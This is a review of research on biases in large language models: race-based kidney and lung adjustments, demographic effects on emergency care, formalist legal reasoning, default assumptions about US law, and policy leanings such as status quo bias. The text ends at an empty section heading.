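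Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four chatbots nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the old race adjustment for kidney function even when the question didn't mention race. All four described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and white people, but correctly denied that white people have larger brains. They also gave race-based answers about lung capacity when the question mentioned a Black patient.

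Those chatbots are now out of date, and later tests gave mixed results. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) put the same nine questions to Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. The model's answers about lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race were sound, but some of the old behaviour remained in its other answers.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the adjustment that models apply instead of asking them to explain the formula. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, races and creatinine levels, asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function, and fitted a formula of the same form as the medical one to the answers. GPT-4 in effect multiplied the estimates for Black patients by 1.153, almost exactly as the abandoned formula did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet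 multiplied them by 1.227, more than the formula did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro by only 1.008. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how current assistants would do, but they do show that the problem wasn't inevitable even then.

This bias differs from ordinary prejudice because experts endorsed the adjustment for two decades. A model that applied it in 2019 would have matched specialist opinion at the time. Expert guidance can change in a single announcement, while the older text remains in the training data. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports that the change came even later for lungs. The American and European professional societies endorsed race-neutral equations in 2023, the year Omiye and colleagues ran their tests, so the chatbots' training text could hardly have reflected the change. Expert opinion is still divided on some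 other formulas. The same review notes that some groups urge caution about removing race from them, because it can be a strong predictor and leaving it out might widen some disparities.

### When the patient's description changes

A model may also recommend different care for the same symptoms depending on who the patient is. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest test, in which a team at the New York hospital group and medical school gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different descriptions of the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) adds that the models recommended mental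 health assessments about six to seven times more often for some patients described as LGBTQIA+ than for other groups.

The income result could come from confusing what doctors do with what they should do. If poorer patients in the training text get fewer scans because they can't pay for them, a model that repeats the pattern will describe ordinary practice accurately but give bad advice. This explanation is a guess, as the study wasn't designed to find the cause.

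In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, who include members of the same team, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41 to 73 percent of cases for comparable groups. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) found similar problems in the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Sex, ethnicity, income and insurance could all affect their output. Qwen, for example, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

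Other recent tests found little or no bias. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's diagnoses and small differences in Claude Sonnet 4.5's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The study made 108 comparisons for each type of model, so it's hard to tell such small differences from chance.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, some with several settings, on six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians. They varied the patient's race and sex, sometimes stating them and sometimes only implying them through a name. To rule out chance, they also measured how often a model changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study showed a reliable difference,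 and the ratings of pain severity were nearly identical across groups. The results for opioids were less precise. In a smaller study of four models, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients got a strong opioid.

These findings are compatible with those of Omar and colleagues. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, whereas the most striking differences in the emergency cases involved income and sexual orientation. The tasks also differed, and a model that treats everyone's pain alike may still send gay patients to a psychiatrist. Random variation could explain a gap of a few percentage points, but not a recommendation that GPT-5 made 100 percent of the time.

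Young and Matthews's most important result may be that the same white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6 percent of responses from one configuration and 93 percent from another. Some of this gap may come from differences in software and prompt format, but it is far larger than any difference they found between patients. A hospital that only checked whether its model treated Black and white patients alike could approve one that gives nearly everybody the high dose.

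### Whose guidelines, and whose medicine?

Medical guidelines differ between countries, partly because populations, budgets and available treatments differ. A model that follows American guidelines by default could recommend a scan that a rural clinic in Malawi doesn't have, or a drug that the patient's health service doesn't pay for. This is plausible, given how much of the training text is in English, but there is little evidence that it happens.

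Much of what is known concerns the standards used to judge models rather than the models themselves. Chandak and colleagues compared models with US physicians, and Basu wrote his prompts in English and assumed US clinical norms. The reformed kidney formula is also American. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, points out that researchers had barely tested in diverse populations outside North America whether removing race changes estimates of heart risk. A study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam has begun to test this. A model that switched to the newest American formula everywhere would correct an inherited assumption about race but might introduce a new assumption that the formula works equally well in all populations.

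A study by Han and colleagues indirectly suggests that a model's defaults can fit another population poorly. They derived formulas from three models' estimates of ten-year heart disease risk and applied them to 357,113 British adults. GPT-4's formula predicted an average risk of 13.7 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11.8 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 7.9 percent. Only 6.4 percent of these people had a heart attack or the most common type of stroke within ten years. Since doctors use such estimates to decide who should take statins, overestimates like these would lead to more treatment. But the comparison is rough because the models estimated the risk of cardiovascular disease in general, which includes conditions besides these two. The Framingham score, a long-established American formula, predicted 14.2 percent, so these older models overestimated risk no more than it did.

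A direct test would use patients for whom American guidelines and another country's guidelines recommend different treatments. The researcher would ask the model about each patient without naming a country, then ask again naming each country in turn. If the first answer nearly always matched the American guideline, the model would have an American default. If the answer still matched it after the researcher named the other country, the problem would be more serious, because users couldn't fix it by saying where they live.

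There is even less evidence on traditional medicine. One of the 12 preferences Basu tested was for "natural" treatment, and it made the models' recommendations less aggressive. That suggests the models took the preference as a request for less treatment, but a rating of aggressiveness can't show whether they suggested a herbal remedy, warned that one might interact with the patient's heart drugs or recommended a lower dose.

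A model would be biased if it demanded more evidence for a remedy because of where it came from, but not simply because it declined to recommend an unproven one. To test for this bias, a researcher could describe the same trial, with the same benefits and side effects, and attribute the treatment to a drug company in one version and to traditional Chinese or Ayurvedic medicine in the other. Both versions would also have to say that the product's purity had been verified, since doubts about purity might justify different advice. If the model then recommended the company's drug more often, the treatment's origin would be influencing its advice.

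## What theory of law do models apply?

Judges disagree about whether they should weigh competing principles case by case, as doctors have to. Legal formalism is the view that judges should apply legal rules as written and set aside sympathy and consequences. Suppose a library charges a daily fine for late books, and a borrower returns one three weeks late because she was in hospital. A formalist librarian would charge the full fine because the policy has no exception for illness. Legal realism starts from the observation that judges' decisions often also depend on their views about fairness, policy and the people involved. A realist wouldn't be surprised if most librarians decided to waive the fine and then looked for a clause that allowed it. Many realists also think this is often for the best.

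A judge's freedom depends partly on whether the law is a rule or a standard. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a rule, and anyone who knows the driver's speed can apply it. A law against driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions is a standard, because someone has to judge what speed was reasonable on that road in that weather.

Formalists have hoped since at least Jeremy Bentham's time to make law more predictable, and the most ambitious imagined laws that a machine could apply without human judgement (Surden 2024, *The Law of Conservation of Judgment*). This idea now matters in practice, since surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

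### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a case that Spamann and Klöhn had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a trial court has convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The legal question on appeal is whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his support towards the crimes.

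Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the case files included an earlier decision that such proof was unnecessary, which supports the conviction, and the other half included a decision that it was required, which supports reversal. The defendant was either a man who deeply regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A formalist should respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's later conduct.

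Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction:

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

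GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent but not to sympathy, while the judges were harder on the unsympathetic man. The judges also upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when precedent was on his side, which neither theory predicts. With only 31 judges spread over four versions, a few unusual votes could have produced this result.

GPT-4o was formalist only in comparison with the judges, since it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that precedent opposed. Those decisions weren't necessarily mistakes, because the precedent wasn't binding. But changing the precedent changed the share of convictions GPT-4o upheld by only 22 percentage points, compared with 32 for the students. Posner and Saran suspect that the model tends to uphold convictions because appeal courts usually uphold the decisions they review.

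The participants also explained their decisions, and none mentioned sympathy. The judges wrote as though they had simply applied the law, but the pattern of their votes suggests otherwise.

### What prompting changed

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed that work as irrelevant. It treated the two defendants alike and stopped responding to precedent. When they told it to take a legal realist approach to the sympathetic man's case, with precedent against him, it upheld the conviction every time and explained why the existing rule was good policy. When they asked it how 25 judges would vote, it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in every version.

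The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. The model also followed precedent more closely under this prompt than before. Posner and Saran think treating the two men differently made it more like the judges. By their own description, however, it was *more* likely to agree with the conviction of the sympathetic man, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

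They also tested six later models, and five were closer to the students than to the judges. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, and so did GPT-4.1 at one of its two randomness settings. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about the defendant because it read summaries of the longest documents, while these models could read everything. But those cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

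Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the test, showed no sympathy effect. Its decisions differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average and from the students' by 33, as one would expect of a model that followed precedent almost every time. GPT-4.1 was the only model closer to the judges, but at one setting it tended to decide against precedent, so resembling the judges in this experiment is not always a sign of sophistication.

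### The car accident cases

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary case than a war crimes appeal, one that Klerman and Spamann wrote for an experiment with 61 federal judges. A woman is badly injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge has to decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which would give her the full amount, or Kansas law, which would cap it at $250,000.

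In some versions the case is in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In others it is in South Dakota, which has a standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic.

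In all 200 runs, GPT-5 reached the answer that Klerman and Spamann considered correct, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, GPT-4o 90 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 75 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the two people lived.

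The judges tended to avoid the Kansas cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although it was the expected answer in 46 percent. The shortfall was larger under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran think many of the judges considered it unjust to deny a seriously injured woman most of her damages. Some older models also avoided the cap, but GPT-5 did not.

### Is the model the better judge?

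Posner and Saran don't draw that conclusion, partly because they doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one correct answer. Under the standard, judges consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there. If a court could reasonably accept that argument, the judge made no error, and the real gap between judges and GPT-5 is smaller than 48 points.

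They also argue that departing from the law can be part of a judge's job. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a judge who bends a rule may prevent a result that nearly everyone would find absurd. On this view, a perfectly formalist judge would endanger the legal system.

This defence works better for the standard than for the rule. In one version of the Wyoming case, the rule clearly required the cap and the injured woman was the more sympathetic party, yet only a third of the judges applied the cap. The others may have had good moral reasons, but most of the opinions didn't mention what the cap would cost her, so a higher court couldn't have examined those reasons.

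In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran also argue that if formalism made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, law students would be better judges too, which they consider absurd. Posner made the same point to an audience in April 2026, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This argument is weaker than it sounds, because students could be better at applying a precedent and still be worse judges overall, since they lack experience of running trials and assessing witnesses.

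The disagreement is about which baseline to use. GPT-5 applied the cap in half its decisions, which is a domain bias in favour of the cap if the judges are the baseline. If the baseline is instead the law as Klerman and Spamann read it, GPT-5 shows no bias and the judges lean against the cap.

### Formalist or obedient?

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested the same tension between law and justice in six experiments with short written cases. They collected about 50,000 decisions and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced law and justice, but models told to follow the law largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and models told to decide according to justice disregarded the legal rules.

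This supports the formalist reading only in part. The models were much more rigid than people when applying the law, and requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. But they abandoned the rules on request, which a committed formalist wouldn't do. The models seem to pursue whichever aim the instruction names and neglect the other. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o had been told that it was an appeal judge, and may have taken this as an instruction to follow the law.

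The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments were a little more flexible than GPT-4o had been in Posner and Saran's. Mentioning sympathy, or asking the models to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist. They also varied much less than people did from one decision to the next. Such consistency is usually good in a court, because similar cases should have similar outcomes, but it carries the same risk as uniform medical advice.

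Obedience doesn't explain everything, though. In one experiment, GPT-4o's behavior looks more like a preference for rules. *AI and the Law*, Katz's summary of his research, describes the experiment, in which one party to a contract falls into genuine hardship. People sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally correct.

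### Where the formalism might come from

Posner and Saran's main explanation is what they call the "official story". Judges justify their decisions by citing statutes and precedents, whatever else influenced them, and textbooks mostly describe judging the same way. A model trained on this writing learns how judges explain their decisions rather than how they reach them. For example, the judges in the war crimes experiment did not mention sympathy in their opinions.

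Their other explanation is that developers train models to respect the rule of law. Posner and Saran write that their conclusion about the official story wouldn't apply to models trained on human feedback. But the assistants they tested had already been through post-training, so their results can't separate its effect from that of the legal texts.

Newer models may also follow the law more often simply because they are better at working out what it requires. The car accident file is long and easy to muddle, with four states and two people who may have moved between them. GPT-4o made mistakes in some of its written opinions, while GPT-5 made none. This skill can't explain why a model ignores sympathy, but it could explain much of the improvement from 90 percent to GPT-5's 100 percent.

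To test whether the assistant's formalism comes from the official story in legal texts or from post-training, researchers could give the war crimes file to both the assistant and its base model, a comparison already used to study where models' values come from. The base model would need the file in the form of an unfinished judgment to complete. If the base model already ignored sympathy, the legal texts would be the likely source of the formalism, whereas if only the assistant ignored it, the likely source would be post-training. Researchers could then give the assistant the same file without casting it as a judge or mentioning the law. If it began to weigh sympathy, its formalism would depend on the instruction.

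### Ordinary meaning and the reasonable person

Some judges ask models a narrower question, about how ordinary people understand a word. Textualists, who now dominate the interpretation of statutes in US courts, read a law according to its ordinary meaning when it was passed. In 2024 the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom suggested that models could help determine ordinary meaning, in a case about whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. In a later case he asked three models what "physically restrained" means. They consistently answered that it requires tangible force, which fitted his view that a robber doesn't physically restrain a cashier by pointing a gun at him.

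Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, argues for a similar use. Courts often have to decide what a reasonable person would do or understand, and judges mostly rely on their own intuition. Pepsi once ran an advertisement that seemed to offer a fighter jet in exchange for points, and a judge dismissed a claim against the company, ruling that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. The advertisement was aimed at teenagers, whose reactions a judge may find hard to guess.

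Arbel tested whether models could do better by repeating three published experiments that had been run on laypeople. In one, people judged how negligent someone was for failing to take a precaution before an accident. On a 21-point scale, they rated the failure 5 points worse if 90 percent of people took the precaution than if 10 percent did. They rated it only 1.1 points worse if the precaution was cheap enough to be worth taking, a difference that could have been due to chance. Legal textbooks, by contrast, teach that cost should matter more than custom.

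Arbel gave the same cases to seven models, using a new session each time so that they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The models were told to answer as ordinary Americans. Like people, they gave more weight to custom than to cost, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did the reverse. But the effects were larger than in people, at 9.7 points for custom and 4.4 for cost. The models also reproduced an odd result about consent. People think that a customer who is shopping for reward points cares more about a lie about the points than a lie about what the product is, but that the lie about the points undermines his consent less.

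These results count against the simple view that models absorbed only what legal texts teach, since cost should then have come first. Custom came first even when Arbel didn't ask the models to play a layperson, although by less (8.5 points against 6.8). The same kind of model can therefore apply precedent strictly when acting as a judge and still reason about negligence much as the public does.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. He would have judges consult them as they consult a dictionary, and explain any departure from the result. The exaggerated effects are a serious limitation even for this use. A jury has to decide whether or not a defendant was negligent, and a model that doubles the effect of custom could make a case that divides the public look clear.

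Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object even to a model that predicts public opinion accurately. Their example is a sign that bans vehicles from a park. Whether a baby stroller counts as a vehicle depends on how much context the judge includes, such as the purpose of the ban or what people usually do in parks. Whoever writes the prompt has to choose that context, and the choice can decide the case. Even if every judge used the same prompt and model, the company that built the model would then be making those choices, and they would be harder to see.

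Pruss and Allen also argue that there is no fact for the model to find, because textualists look for what a law would convey to a *reasonable* reader, and deciding who is reasonable involves a value judgement. Two researchers who tested ChatGPT on the park sign tried several prompts and settled on one whose answers resembled an existing survey. Pruss and Allen think this reconstructs the survey rather than discovering a meaning. Finally, even a perfect poll wouldn't give a judge authority to decide as the public would, because the US Constitution gives the job of deciding to courts.

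Most of these objections apply equally to surveys, and some apply to dictionaries, so they don't show that a model is a worse guide than what judges use now. Arbel, Pruss and Allen agree that a model shouldn't decide the case. They differ over whether its answer would restrain judges or give them another source to search for the answer they want. That depends on how stable the answers are, and Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* describes experiments by a student named Chen in which models were less consistent than many people assume. A court could limit the problem by requiring judges to publish every prompt they tried.

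### Whose law?

GPT-5 got its perfect score on a file that named the court and contained all the relevant law. Someone who asks a chatbot about unemployment insurance may not mention a country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested how chatbots answer when the user names no country. They put 60 short prompts on subjects such as taxes, labour rights and free speech to seven American and Chinese models, in English and Chinese.

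When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5 percent of the answers to English prompts assumed US law, and 53.3 percent of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law. All seven models showed the same tendency, so a model's country of origin can't be the whole explanation. Without that requirement, answers to English prompts were often general or compared several countries, so the system prompt caused some of the commitment to one country's law.

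The prompts were bare phrases like "Legal protections against discrimination", and real users usually provide more context. But *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with questions that people had actually asked chatbots. A default American perspective was among the four most frequent failures of the three current models it tested, though the questions covered health, money and other subjects as well as law.

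Assuming US law for a question in English is a reasonable guess if most users are American. It becomes a domain bias when the model doesn't disclose the assumption, because a user in Canada or India may not notice that the answer describes US law. Language is an especially poor guide to which country's law applies for immigrants, who may ask in Chinese about their rights in California. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is or state which country its answer covers.

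Their figures don't show whether models favour common law more generally. In common law, the tradition of England and many of its former colonies, past decisions bind later courts, whereas most of continental Europe and Latin America relies mainly on written codes. A researcher could test this by asking a model in German how courts settle a contract dispute, since German speakers live mostly in countries with codes. An answer that relied on juries and binding precedent would suggest that the model had assumed common law despite the language of the question.

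## Which way do models lean on public policy?

Whether a country should adopt, keep or repeal a law is a question of policy. Models are usually reported to lean left on such questions, but a policy recommendation has several parts, and a model can be biased in any of them.

Take a proposal to raise the minimum wage. An adviser has to predict what the increase would do to pay and to jobs, decide how much each matters, and decide how good the overall result must be to justify a change. In symbols, the adviser recommends the change if

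Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ > *c*

Here *e*ᵢ is the predicted effect on goal *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight of that goal, and *c* is the threshold for supporting a change. Suppose the adviser scores the effect on pay at +6 and the effect on jobs at −4, gives each a weight of 1, and sets the threshold at 1. The sum is 2, so the adviser supports the increase. Any one of three changes would make the adviser oppose it: predicting −6 for jobs, giving jobs a weight of 1.5, or setting the threshold at 3. An opinion questionnaire would record the same "no" in each case.

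### Predicting what a policy does

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the predictions separately, using 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each about the direction of one thing's effect on another. Twenty models read a description of the setting and predicted whether the effect was positive, negative, insignificant or mixed.

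To find the politically contested cases, the researchers had four models label the result that a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect, without showing the models the published result. The two expectations differed in 1,056 cases. In 878 of these, the published result matched one of the two expectations, the intervention supporter's in 507 cases and the free-market supporter's in 371.

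All 20 models did worse on contested findings than on the others. Seventeen were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention, by an average of 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 for open-weight ones. The gap was largest in health care (20 points) and welfare (15 points), and was only 1 point in trade. It persisted across five rewordings of the prompt.

This design has a big advantage over an opinion test because a published estimate supplies the right answer, so the model's values shouldn't matter. In an opinion test, a model that favours a higher minimum wage may be wrong about jobs, or it may just give more weight to low pay, which nobody can mark as an error. A wrong prediction is also harder for a user to notice than an opinion, because it looks like a summary of the evidence.

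The accuracy gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If a forecaster knew only that 58 percent of contested findings favour intervention, and guessed at random in that proportion, she would be right about 58 percent of the findings that favour intervention and 42 percent of those that favour the market. Her accuracy would show a gap of 16 points, even though her guesses favoured intervention as often as the literature does.

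Something similar seems to happen with the models. When they predicted one side's expected result, they chose the intervention side 59.5 percent of the time, against 57.7 percent in the published findings. Lee and colleagues also report the direction of the errors, calculated as the number that lean towards intervention minus the number that lean towards the market, as a percentage of all errors:

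| Model | Accuracy when evidence favours intervention | Accuracy when evidence favours the market | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +16.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −10.2 |

GPT-5.2 has a gap of 10 points, but its errors lean almost equally in both directions, with about 130 findings wrong on each side. The gap arises because there were fewer findings on the market side. Qwen's errors lean towards intervention, and Opus's towards the market. Averaged over all 20 models, the lean towards intervention is about 4 percent of errors. Lee and colleagues also compared 352 findings of similar difficulty from each side, and the gap hardly shrank. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but this comparison doesn't remove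 the effect of the base rate, because the models' expectations stayed the same.

So the average model departs only slightly from the published literature, but the literature may itself be biased. Lee and colleagues chose leading journals because reviewers there scrutinise the methods closely, though they acknowledge that researchers choose which questions to study and that some results are more publishable than others. If economists mostly study programmes that they expect to work, or if journals prefer papers that find an effect, the published record will make interventions look more effective than they are. A model that repeated the record would then get a perfect score despite sharing its bias.

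The test also covers only the direction of an effect, so a minimum wage that eliminates a hundred jobs and one that eliminates a hundred thousand count as the same finding. Models produced the labels for what each side expects. Two economics professors approved 94 and 98 percent of the labels in a sample of 126, but they saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement easier.

The most recent models in the test tended to have smaller gaps or none, so the "17 of 20" figure partly reflects older systems. GPT-5.2 is an exception, with a 10-point gap.

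### Weighing the goals

Two advisers who agree about every effect of a policy can still disagree about adopting it because they weigh the effects differently. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) measured how GPT-4o mini weighs them with a conjoint experiment, in which a researcher varies several features of a proposal at once and calculates from the answers how much each feature counts. The model played a minister or a central bank governor and scored a proposal from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt). The five proposals included a fiscal stimulus and a tax reform. Each came with forecasts for seven outcomes, and each forecast had a higher and a lower version, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations per proposal and 640 in all. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times.

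A forecast of higher unemployment lowered the score by 16 points on average. Forecasts of more environmental harm and more inequality each lowered it by 14 points, greater risk to banks by 13, higher public debt by 9 and higher inflation by 7. Faster growth raised it by only 3 points. Chupilkin describes these priorities as left of centre.

The weights depend on the numbers in the forecasts, though. Inflation was either near 2 percent or at 5 percent, and it would presumably have counted for more if the higher figure had been 15 percent. The weight on growth is harder to explain this way, because the better forecast put growth 1.5 percentage points above the worse one, which most finance ministers would consider a large gain. But even the worse forecast had growth rising, so none of the model's choices involved a slump.

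The model gave inflation more weight when it played a central bank governor, at 13 points rather than the 5 or 6 it gave elsewhere. It still gave more weight to unemployment (17 points) and the risk to banks (18 points), even though many central banks' main task is to keep prices stable.

Chupilkin didn't give the scenarios to economists or voters, so the experiment shows the order of the model's priorities but not how much they differ from people's. Four other models also gave unemployment the most weight when they judged the fiscal stimulus, but reducing unemployment is a common reason for a stimulus, and all five models are now obsolete.

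### Dividing a social budget

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, made the trade-offs stricter by giving models a fixed sum to divide. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 each split the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas, six times per country. The researchers compared the 48 budgets with approximate figures for what European countries spend:

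| Area | Actual share of social spending | Average share in the models' budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% |
| Family and children | 8–10% | 6% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% |

This pattern doesn't fit a left–right scale. The budgets cut pensions by about two-thirds and doubled spending on employment, whereas a left-wing budget might be expected to be generous to both pensioners and the unemployed. They also quadrupled spending on housing, which a right-wing budget would be unlikely to do. The models differed a good deal from each other. In Spain, GPT-4o gave pensions 8 percent and Claude gave them 26 percent. Claude divided its budget in almost the same way as DeepSeek, a Chinese model, so the developer's country doesn't explain the differences.

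Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect what people talk about rather than what governments pay for. Newspapers constantly cover the housing crisis but say little about the pensions paid every month. This is plausible, but the prompt could also explain the result. It mentioned Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment, and housing shortages in German cities, so the models may simply have responded to the problems they were given. But the prompt also mentioned ageing populations in both countries, and this didn't lead the models to prioritise pensions.

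Part of the shortfall comes from the comparison itself. The actual shares for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing add up to roughly 94 percent. The models had no separate disability category, but they had to fund the other five as well as education, justice, the environment and several other areas, so some of their shares had to be lower than the actual ones.

Actual spending is also a questionable baseline for what a country should spend. A voter can reasonably want more money for housing. But governments have promised most of the pension money to people who have already paid in, and a minister who adopted GPT-4o's budget would have to break those promises. The models' budgets are defensible as statements of priorities but not as budgets for next year, and a user can't tell from the numbers which of the two the model has produced.

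Only Claude changed its priorities much between the two countries. It put pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed nearly the same budget for both.

### Keeping what exists

A model can also apply a higher standard to a new policy than to an old one. Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada tested this with climate-related questions. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that they wrote 7,548 queries about policy, cars, recipes and home heating and put each to at least six of 11 models, for nearly 55,000 prompts in all.

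Six chatbots supported a policy about 70 percent of the time when it already existed and about 34 percent when it was new. The policy questions were the most tightly controlled. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios and raised the loss from the trade-off in each one from 1 to 100 percent, one percentage point at a time. They presented every version both as a new plan and as an existing one, and collected 28,800 responses in total. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against introducing the pause, but if it is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

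(The researchers also calculated that the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, turned this into "7.5 times more likely", which is a different claim. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so they rise much faster than the chance itself, which only doubled.)

This comparison can reveal inconsistency even if we don't know whether turbines should pause for birds. A chatbot that opposes the pause as a new policy but defends it as an existing one isn't applying a consistent view of the trade-off. The chatbots also behaved alike, with differences between them accounting for only 6.2 percent of the variation.

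Some preference for existing policies is sensible, because they have at least proved workable and repealing them takes time and money. People also have this tendency. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large representative sample rated a town layout that favoured walking and cycling. Those who read that it was planned rated it lower than those who read that it was already in place. As far as the published example shows, the Waterloo prompts didn't mention any time or money needed to change a policy, so a chatbot would have had to assume them.

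A tendency to say "no" could also produce much of the same result, even if the chatbot gave no weight to the status quo. In the wind turbine example, "no" preserves the current policy whether the staffer asks about introducing the pause or repealing it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models preferred inaction more strongly than people did and also had a yes–no bias that people lacked, so their advice depended on how the question was phrased. Asking whether to *keep* the existing policy would distinguish a tendency to say "no" from a preference for the status quo, because a chatbot that tends to say "no" would then advise abandoning the policy.

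The researchers saw no strong sign of status quo bias in the chatbots' recipes or heating recommendations. About 40 percent of the recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21 percent of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps. The chatbots were about four times as likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. It may also be good advice, since such a driver probably has somewhere to charge the car.

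The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. A model that favoured the status quo should match current sales, so the chatbots may be relying on text from a time when fewer people bought electric cars.

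Wynes worries about the bias's effect on the climate, because the way most people live now produces high emissions. But the bias has no fixed political direction. In the wind turbine example, the existing policy gives up some emissions savings to protect birds, so the chatbot's support for keeping it is slightly bad for the climate, and its opposition to the new policy is slightly good. A model with this bias would defend both an existing welfare programme and an existing tax cut. Grok 4.20 was an extreme case in the Swiss referendums, where it rejected nearly every proposal from either side.

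### What the newspaper audit counted

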